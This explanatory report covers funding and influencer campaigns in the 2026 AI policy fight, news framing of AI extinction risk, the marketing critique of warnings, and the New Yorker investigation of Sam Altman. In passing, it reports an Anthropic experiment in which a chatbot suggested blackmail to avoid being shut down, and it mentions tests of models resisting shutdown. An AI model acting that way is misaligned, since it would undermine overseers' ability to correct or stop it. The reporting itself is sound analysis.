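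Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* later used this kind of estimate to advertise three months of paid, full-time work for 20 people. It justified the program by citing a return of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, which it called "attention arbitrage". That figure comes from channels that already had an audience. One commenter on the estimate pointed out that evaluating this kind of project as a whole would also mean counting the channels that failed. Twenty newcomers will probably do worse than the average surviving channel, although one big success could make up for the rest.

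### The industry side

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. By early 2026 it had raised at least $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity. It gave $500,000 to Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

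Build American AI says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, which drew 10 to 12 million views. If nearly all the supporters came that way, each cost about a dollar, and about one view in 20 produced a sign-up. The supporters are probably real people, but they may not know what they joined. One advertisement read "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation, but the group's template letter asks legislators to remove unnecessary regulations.

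Build American AI also paid influencers. Taylor Lorenz, who later criticised Coxon for offering no proof, first reported this in *Wired* after the agency SM4 invited her to take part. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, reprints parts of her article. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI in posts about family life. Megan Linke, who posts about children's sports, said that AI keeps her organised and that it was important to "keep building it here in the US". In the second phase, SM4 offered $5,000 per TikTok video for warnings about China. The sample script has the speaker say that she "just learned" China might get her children's data and take American jobs, which makes the paid message sound like something a friend has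 just found out.

Linke and another influencer labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* describes a third case, a 1 April Instagram post by Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers. When *Wired* saw the post, it too had only an advertising label. When The Insider checked later, the text also named Build American AI as a partner, but most people who saw the post in its first days would have missed that. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the campaign. OpenAI's denial is compatible with the Brockmans' donations, which were personal.

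$5,000 is not much by advertising standards. Microsoft and Google have paid creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months, according to Mint's *Tech giants offer up to $600,000 to promote AI*. Those deals promote products rather than policies, and some creators refuse them. Jack Lepiarz, a Renaissance-fair performer with over 7 million followers, turns down every AI deal because he thinks the technology will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

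Spending continued through the autumn of 2026. Two days before Coxon resigned, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* that technology executives were paying for a wave of advertisements in favour of data centres. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns before the November midterm elections. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan concerns AI, so voters could watch such an advertisement without learning what its funders wanted.

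The most detailed evidence on undisclosed payments comes from *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November by Model Republic, an outlet linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the AI industry. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that many influencers' links passed through the same tracking address on the way to an article. He traced the address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators per click or sign-up. Over 80 influencers on X had shared these links in at least two dozen AI campaigns, the latest of which ended on 10 November. Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, while only three favoured caution about AI.

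Most of the posts carried no sign of payment. One was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI. Others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the commentator who disputed how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Schachtel is also senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks. The tracking links are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns but weaker evidence about who paid for each one. Urban Legend declined to comment.

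Advocates of regulation have large political budgets too. In July, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards. Public First Action presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech", though in March its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

### The charge that funders manufactured distrust

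*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a November 2025 post on X in which Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count they have given over $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, and she concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

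Weiss-Blatt's work supports the claim that a few people fund much of the movement, but Sacks also needs to show that their money caused the distrust. Only part of the $1 billion can have paid for publicity, because the total includes research. Mint reports that generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on digital advertising in the United States in 2025 alone. If opinion followed spending, Americans should have become fonder of AI, although chatbot advertisements may do little to build trust in the industry.

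Sacks's main evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways, including what their newspapers may print, that the gap is very little evidence of the donors' influence. A fairer test would be to compare the United States with rich democracies where these donors have spent almost nothing. If Sacks is right, people there should be much keener on AI than Americans are.

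Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. The Seismic Foundation, itself an AI safety group, likewise found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. This is a good argument against the idea that donors persuaded Americans to fear extinction, but a weaker one against the idea that they made Americans more hostile to AI, because some campaigners deliberately talk about jobs and children when those messages work better.

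Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also sees huge potential benefits. That describes its intentions but doesn't show what effect its money had. Adelstein made the more basic point that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people are worried about it.

The accusation has since taken other forms. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate whether advocacy networks with foreign links were shaping the American debate about AI to suit China. In September critics said that a funded network had orchestrated the response to Coxon. But Build American AI also used paid promotion, so if that were enough to show that an opinion is fake, the views of its half a million supporters would be fake too.

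### Telling bought reach from existing demand

A sponsor may pay for a video that people turn out to want and that nobody would otherwise have made. Comparing ControlAI's 8,000 views with SciShow's 1.8 million can't show whether this happened, because SciShow's subscribers would have watched an episode about something else. A more useful comparison is with other SciShow episodes from the same weeks. If the AI episode did about as well as one on volcanoes, ControlAI bought access to an audience. If it did three times as well, the subject probably attracted people.

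A low ratio of likes to views can help identify views that came from advertising. Trazzi gives the example of a podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes, a rate of 0.25%, which he says is 20 to 40 times lower than normal for a video of that size. Bought views should also stop when the spending stops, while a video that people recommend to each other should keep gaining views.

Spartz's channel offers some evidence of demand. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. It may not have needed more paid exposure, since many people were evidently willing to watch, but they may have been more interested in murder than in AI safety. Channels that can support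 themselves are better evidence. The podcast Cognitive Revolution had earned about $500,000, by Abramovitch's rough estimate, against costs of $750,000, so revenue from its audience, even if only through advertisements, covered most of its costs.

A campaign could test whether paid promotion raises concern about AI by randomly choosing half of a set of similar towns, advertising only in those, and polling residents of all the towns before and after. Neither side appears to have published such a test, though either could afford one.

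Better records of who pays would also help. Transformer could estimate what Build American AI spent on sign-ups because Google and Meta publish data on political advertisements. Dowdell had no such archive for influencers' posts and had to work backwards from redirected links. If platforms published the payer's name and the number of paid views for every sponsored post, anyone could subtract the paid views from the total.

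## How news coverage frames AI risk and the people who run AI companies

Reporters can spread a warning about AI without a sponsor. They choose which risks to cover, whom to quote and whom to blame. Until at least late 2024, they wrote far more about AI's effects on jobs, elections and privacy than about extinction.

### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 16,312 of these as describing actual or possible harm from AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

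| Type of risk | Share of articles that report harms |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as lost jobs, deception and election interference) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy, discrimination and copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance and harm to mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as sexual images and incitement to violence) | 8.3% |
| Existential (such as extinction and loss of control) | 7.2% |
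| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could report several kinds of risk, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The existential category includes losses of control that lead to war or cyber conflict, so the share for extinction alone is probably lower. The 7.2% is a share of the articles that report a harm, and equals just under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

GPT-4o made many mistakes in the sorting, and the researchers dropped six other categories because it performed too poorly on them. In each category they kept, it found at least 70% of the harms that belonged there, but in some of them only about 65% of the harms it included were correct. These errors partly cancel out in the totals. For example, if the model puts 100 harms in a category, and the 65 that belong there are 70% of the true total, the true total is about 93. The ranking is probably about right, since societal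 risks appeared seven times as often as existential ones. Smaller differences are less certain, such as right-leaning outlets mentioning existential risk in 9.1% of articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%.

In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at politics. They analysed 12,385 articles from six countries, drawn from the same news database and dates as the first study, so many of the articles probably appear in both. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks, and its sorting matched the sorting done by hand much more closely than before. Priorities varied between countries, with economic, social and environmental harms appearing in 44.6% of South African articles but 25.1% of Israeli ones.

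This scheme groups extinction with problems such as chatbots giving unreliable answers, under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in 20% of American articles. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about the unreliable chatbots, and right-leaning ones about mass harm, extinction and loss of control. The researchers give examples of this difference but don't count it, and only about 460 of their 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

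Misuse of AI was the most common subject in right-leaning outlets, at 43.1% of their articles, and it was nearly as common in left-leaning outlets, at 36.2%. But the two groups blamed different people and told nearly opposite stories, which these percentages don't show. Right-leaning outlets accused the government of using AI to push a left-wing agenda, while left-leaning outlets worried that AI would help spread far-right conspiracy theories.

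Anthis and colleagues used software to find clusters of words that appear in similar contexts in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They did not measure how common each risk was. On Twitter, one cluster contained "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". The nearest equivalent in the newspapers contained both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", which suggests that newspapers connected catastrophe with military robots at least as much as with superintelligence.

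All these articles date from before November 2024, so they can't show how coverage changed after Jacob Coxon resigned. Axios wrote that people outside the laboratories increasingly took the September 2026 warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment about probabilities. The share of coverage about extinction must have risen that month, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

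### Whom reporters treat as experts

None of the three studies recorded which sources reporters quoted. An older study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, found that a third of the sources in British news about AI came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. These figures predate ChatGPT by four years and may be out of date.

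The complaint has since changed. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says that journalists covering Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger mostly assumed that the people who make a technology know best. His example is a BBC *Newsnight* interview on 9 September, in which Geoffrey Hinton said Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that reporters believe industry insiders, whether hopeful or fearful, and confine critics to a "sceptics box".

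Ball and Bender's point holds for some claims more than others. Hubinger is an excellent source on whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. He has less of an advantage in predicting what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has worked with one. A reporter could ask him how he arrived at 10% and what would change his estimate. The news site Zeteo tried another format, publishing a warning by Nate Soares and a reply by the technology critic Paris Marx on consecutive days. That gave the critic equal space but left readers to judge between two essays that may rely on different facts.

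### Steward, salesman, prophet, ruler, rival

News stories tend to portray AI executives in a few familiar roles, and the same event can support more than one. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The company gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. Told that way, the story presents Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a responsible steward.

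The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* portrays Amodei as a salesman instead. It calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also notes that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous in 2019, then released it without any disaster. But the column accepts that Anthropic's evidence about Mythos was "unsettling", and it criticizes the publicity more than the facts.

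According to the column, fear sells because people find an argument more persuasive if the speaker admits its weaknesses, an effect shown in studies since the 1940s. This doesn't fit the Mythos case very well, because a company that says its model can find flaws other people missed is boasting about the model's ability as well as admitting to a danger.

Amodei often appears as a reluctant prophet too, warning about a technology while building it, as when he warned in January 2026 about the loss of entry-level white-collar jobs. This role gives reporters a reason to look for inconsistency. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* contrasts the danger he describes with his cautious policy proposals, and asks why they are "so timid". It argues that the mismatch makes his warnings easy to dismiss as hype, in which case he starts to look like a salesman again.

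*The New Yorker*'s investigation of Sam Altman, also from April 2026, is the main example of the "untrustworthy ruler" frame, which presents a powerful person whose honesty is in doubt. Stories with this frame can hold an executive to account for specific acts, which stories about "the industry" often can't.

Feuds between executives are easy to write about because each insult is a new event. Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight*, from January 2026, recalls that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly accused Amodei of fearmongering six months earlier. A story about the feud can report that accusation without examining the factual question of whether Amodei exaggerates the danger. When Mark Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence" in July 2025, Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*,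 highlighted Zuckerberg's digs at competitors, whom he accused of wanting people to live on a "dole" of AI's output. Jackson also noted that the letter contained very little about safety, which a report focused only on the feud could easily have missed.

There seems to be no large study of how often the press uses each of these roles. The closest evidence comes from Anthis and colleagues, who found a cluster in the newspaper articles where the words nearest to "openai" included "ousted" and "altman". These words presumably refer to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. The dispute was evidently prominent in newspaper coverage of the company, but the cluster doesn't show whom the newspapers blamed.

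### What a story about character leaves out

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished two ways of presenting a public problem. Episodic framing presents it through a particular event or person, such as one family that can't pay its rent. Thematic framing presents the general conditions behind it, such as wages, housing costs and government policy. Iyengar showed people different television reports about the same problem and asked who was responsible. Viewers were more likely to blame the poor for poverty after an episodic report, and to blame society or the government after a thematic one. The difference was smaller for some other problems, including unemployment.

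A profile of an AI executive is mostly episodic. If Iyengar's results carry over, its readers will tend to conclude that the problem is the executive and the solution is a better executive. But if OpenAI replaced Altman with someone scrupulously honest, the company would still be racing several competitors, its investors would still expect an enormous return, and the law would be no stricter about releasing dangerous models. An honest chief executive might warn the public sooner, but would be under much the same pressure to keep going.

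Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him, whatever a profile reveals about him. A thematic story would explain that arrangement and what could change it. A thematic story published in September 2026 might also have compared the FRONTIER Act, which would establish oversight of advanced models, with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until safety rules were in place. A long article about an executive's lies could leave out both bills.

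An AI leader's character matters more when the law is weak, because if no regulator can stop a release, the decision depends heavily on that leader's judgement. A good investigation can also use one person's conduct to show how an institution failed, for example by explaining why a board couldn't enforce its own decision. But an accusation against a person is probably easier to fit into a headline or clip than an account of voting shares, so when other people shorten the story, they are likely to cut the explanation of the institution first.

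### An executive writes the warning

Executives appear in stories about AI risk and also write warnings of their own. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's choices over the next year would have great consequences.

Wang's argument starts from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic had just completed with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. He argues that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the hypothesis, so models will soon be able to automate that research and improve themselves. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He therefore urges society not to accept a "handover" to AI.

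The step from mathematics to AI research is the weakest. A mathematician can check a proof by reasoning, but an AI researcher often has to test an idea by training a model, which takes time and a lot of computing power. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining obstacles. Models could therefore be capable of doing AI research and still make slower progress than his comparison suggests.

In Entman's terms, the post defines a problem clearly and makes a moral judgement, but is vague about the cause and the remedy. Wang blames "lazy thinking" within the industry, meaning the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and the only task is to make it safe. He says the whole industry will probably have to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* pointed out that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley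 statistician quoted by Common Dreams, broadly agreed with the post but noted that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that the government should make it. Fithian himself proposed that companies stop training new frontier models immediately and that an international deal be negotiated with China.

Wang then added a post that presented him and Zuckerberg as responsible stewards. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he conceded that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of this, and said his own point was that "this path is not inevitable". He said he was proud that Meta had delayed its Muse product for months for safety. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve people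 instead of on self-improving AI. That would constrain the companies if they agreed on a specific share and let outsiders check it, but Wang mentioned neither in that post.

Politicians responded to Wang's warning by proposing remedies that Wang had not asked for. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders added a call for a national halt to building data centres.

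### Whether the warnings are marketing

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies hoping for trillion-dollar share sales need investors to believe they are building the most powerful technology in history. In his view, warnings that AI could end human history make it sound that powerful, and so help to sell it whether or not anyone intends them to.

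Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a similar argument about investment, adding that years of such warnings haven't hurt business. Mhairi Aitken, formerly of the Alan Turing Institute, told a reporter whose article appeared in Asharq Al-Awsat that the warnings also help companies avoid regulation. A company that calls for a slowdown looks responsible, which makes legislation seem less urgent. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey suggests in the same article that an official slowdown would also let companies cut unsustainable spending without falling behind competitors.

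The claims about investors and regulation need separate evidence. If the first is true, money should flow more easily after a prominent warning, and if the second is true, laws should be weaker or take longer to pass. Neither Serazio nor Aitken tests these predictions. The success of AI companies during years of warnings is poor evidence for either claim, because their products were improving over the same years.

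Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* gives the most direct reply, arguing that if the warnings are a marketing attempt, they are "a massive failure", because they invite pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations. What happened in September 2026 supports this. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, David Sacks said that Anthropic's share sale must wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) described the companies' worst case as both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election, so warnings that make this more likely are a poor way to attract investors.

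This reply is a stronger objection to the idea of a deliberate plan than to Serazio's argument, which doesn't depend on one. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that executives' vaguer warnings help their companies while employees' blunter ones hurt them. Wang's post could make Meta look both powerful and responsible without committing it to stop anything, but the post's best example of what AI can do came from Anthropic, a competitor.

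Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In their advertising to customers, companies seem to promise help with work and family life. If warnings of extinction are a sales pitch, they must therefore be aimed mainly at investors, who can read financial accounts and don't need to infer a company's value from its employees' fears.

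Motives differ between speakers too. Coxon gave up his unvested shares in Anthropic, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom were writing about superintelligence years before companies sold chatbots. Big Technology notes that speaking out can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. But a whistleblower who spoke out for these rewards would be promoting themselves more than the company.

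If the critics are right that an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence of either danger or safety. People would have to look at other evidence, including what researchers with nothing to sell have found. Darren Jones, the former British Treasury minister who called for a treaty on superintelligence, wrote in a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype", and that governments should step in either way. But the two possibilities call for different laws. Exaggeration before a share sale is a matter for financial regulators, who couldn't do much about a superintelligence.

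Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a different objection, which doesn't depend on motive. In a comment the institute reproduced, she says that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious arguments. A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 can't be falsified until 2030, and an estimate that the chance is 10% couldn't be falsified even then. People who issue warnings could partly meet her demand by predicting earlier steps, such as whether models will resist shutdown in tests or automate most AI research by a certain date. If those steps didn't happen, the case for expecting extinction would weaken.

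Many of the same critics also hold the distraction hypothesis, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says people neglect data centres and AI weapons while they argue about the apocalypse. Surveillance may be another neglected subject. In The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker, who runs the encrypted messaging service Signal, warns that AI agents with access to people's messages and credit cards amount to a backdoor. Experiments have tested the hypothesis on readers, while the content analyses examine news coverage. Up to October 2024, talk of extinction had clearly not pushed jobs, privacy or discrimination out of the news. Environmental harm got little attention, at 1.9% of articles, but editors might have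 ignored it even without the talk of extinction.

### Trust in the people who run AI companies

Few Americans trust AI executives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 74% said they had little trust (29%) or none at all (45%) in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported in the spring that only 5% of respondents to an earlier Quinnipiac poll thought the organisations leading AI development represented their interests.

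Opinions of individual executives vary widely. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes an early May survey of 1,566 registered voters, released by two consulting firms. Each executive's net rating is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Satya Nadella of Microsoft scored −3, Amodei −33, Altman −51 and Zuckerberg −66. The survey came about a month after *The New Yorker*'s investigation, but without an earlier score for Altman from the same pollster, it is unclear whether the article hurt him. Zuckerberg's score is probably due in large part to years of news about Facebook. People with no opinion pull a net rating towards zero, so Amodei may have benefited from being less well known.

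If executives issue warnings to seem candid and win trust, as the *Straits Times* column suggests, they haven't won much, though they might have even less without the warnings. Someone who distrusts Altman may dismiss his talk of danger as salesmanship, or may worry more because he is in charge. Quinnipiac didn't ask directly how distrust affects people's reactions to warnings, but 52% of its respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Respondents may have been thinking of criminals or foreign governments as well as executives.

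## The New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman and its retelling

On 6 April 2026 *The New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Andrew Marantz and Ronan Farrow, best known for exposing the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The article has about 16,000 words, a third as many as *The Great Gatsby* (Daring Fireball, *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*). At 250 words a minute it takes over an hour to read, so a lot of people who know the story probably know it from a headline, a list or a podcast.

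### How Farrow and Marantz built the story

The investigation took about 18 months. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and obtained private records made by two men who had worked closely with Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had compiled about 70 pages of memos from Slack messages and personnel documents in the autumn of 2023. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, he feared Altman enough to send them to the other directors as disappearing messages. One memo opens with a list of things Sutskever thought Altman did consistently, starting with "lying". Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had kept notes for several years and wrote in one of them that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

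Both men later founded their own AI companies, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted on the day the investigation was published. This is a reason to be cautious about what they say now, but a weaker reason to doubt memos that Sutskever wrote while he still worked at OpenAI. According to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman described as 'sociopath' by board member in brutal insider report*, some colleagues told the reporters they suspected that Sutskever and other critics just wanted Altman's job.

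Farrow says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with both reporters, that they spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, including for fact-checking. Marantz says people in Silicon Valley had wondered for years what single discovery made Sutskever turn against Altman, but the reporters found none. The memos describe many small episodes, such as Altman offering two people the same job, and Marantz argues that it takes a very long article to show the pattern.

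The pattern is more convincing if the witnesses are independent. Most of the people the reporters interviewed thought Altman had an unusually strong will to power, but reporters investigating a man's honesty tend to hear from people with complaints. Farrow also says that people could talk about little else after meetings with Altman. Colleagues who compare notes may influence one another, so accounts from 20 colleagues can be weaker evidence than accounts from 20 strangers. Documents written at the time, before the firing became famous, reduce this problem.

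### The allegations and the answers

Several allegations concern what Altman told others at OpenAI about safety. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes posts by Farrow alleging that in late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. The next year, before the release of GPT-4 Turbo, Altman allegedly told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the model didn't need safety approval, and cited the company's top lawyer. When Murati checked, the lawyer said he was "confused where sam got that impression".

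Another director, Tasha McCauley, learned from an employee that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing the required safety checks. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. IBTimes UK reports that he disputes or does not recall several of the events in the article.

Amodei's notes describe a dispute over Microsoft's first big investment, in 2019. In its charter, OpenAI had promised that if another project came close to building human-level AI safely, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Amodei put that promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

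In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which was supposed to work out how to control superintelligence. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters the team got 1% to 2%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". The researchers believed OpenAI kept its better hardware for profitable work, but the company disputes this.

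An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon responded to the article by saying that alignment is still one of the company's largest research programs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the four people, because roon was describing OpenAI in 2026. thezvi accepts that the current work is worth doing but sees no serious plan for aligning superintelligence.

Other allegations concern the company's governance. When Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, the company agreed to an outside investigation of the events, but the investigation produced no written report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received a spoken briefing, which a person with direct knowledge called "an absolute, outright lie". Holden Karnofsky, an earlier director, objected to creating a for-profit arm and voted against it, according to notes from the time, but the minutes record an abstention.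 OpenAI told the reporters that several employees remember him abstaining, and supplied the minutes. The employees' memories are some evidence that he abstained, but the minutes can't settle the dispute because the allegation is that they are wrong.

The angriest public rebuttal concerned Altman's time at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz report that its partners' mistrust led to his removal, and that its founder, Paul Graham, told colleagues Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham replied on X that he never removed Altman and had only asked him to choose between two jobs. As Graham remembers it, the remark about lying was only about Altman's claim that the partners were happy. They weren't, and Graham concluded that Altman was either out of touch or lying. Daring Fireball presents the fact that Graham never says Altman is trustworthy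 as telling. This is fairly weak evidence, since Graham said he was correcting a false account of his own actions and not defending Altman.

Farrow also received close to a dozen calls from officials, investors and competitors alleging that Altman had committed sexual misconduct involving minors. He spent months looking into the claim, but he and Marantz found no evidence for it, and it appears to be untrue. They found that rivals were promoting it, including intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of whom Musk paid. Farrow thinks such smears distract from the better-supported criticism of Altman.

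OpenAI said in a statement that much of the article revisits old events through anonymous claims from people with "clear agendas". In a blog post that Friday, Altman called the article "incendiary" and also discussed an attack on his home, according to AI Productivity's *Sam Altman Responds to New Yorker Profile Questioning His Trustworthiness*.

### How much was already public

OpenAI's complaint about old events is partly right. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid". In May 2024 Toner gave examples, which Fortune (2024) listed. She said the board had no warning of ChatGPT's release, Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, and he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Toner and McCauley also accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying". OpenAI's new board denied their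 claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

Two books followed in 2025. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a critical history of OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the other book's account, by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, of Altman's firing and the shifting alliances behind it. In June 2025, two watchdog groups combined lawsuits, posts and press reports into a collection called the OpenAI Files. Fortune (2025) noted that most of this material was already public. In April 2026, many outlets quoted Sutskever's remark that Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button", which had already appeared by June 2025.

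Farrow and Marantz mostly added better evidence: the contents of the memos, Amodei's notes, and people willing to be named. thezvi, who had followed the firing closely, found their account consistent with his earlier reporting, with a few meaningful new details.

Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, covers some of the same history, especially the change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. But a court has to decide whether someone broke a legal obligation, and a person can be untrustworthy without breaking one. thezvi also thinks the article supports Altman's version of his break with Musk more than Musk's.

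### What readers have to judge

ForkLog's *Dictator and Deceiver* quotes a post in which Farrow explained the headline's question. He wrote that OpenAI started from the belief that AI could be the most dangerous invention in history, so its chief executive had to be exceptionally honest. The board concluded that Altman was not, and the New Yorker article examines whether the board was right.

Readers need to decide both what Altman did and how strict a standard to apply. According to Farrow, even Altman's critics disagree about the standard. Some think a dishonest person in charge of AI endangers everyone, while others see bad management that would be a problem at any important company. Altman used to say without qualification that running an AI company requires unusual integrity. When the reporters asked him again, he replied that many businesses can have a huge impact, and he said yes only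 later, in a statement.

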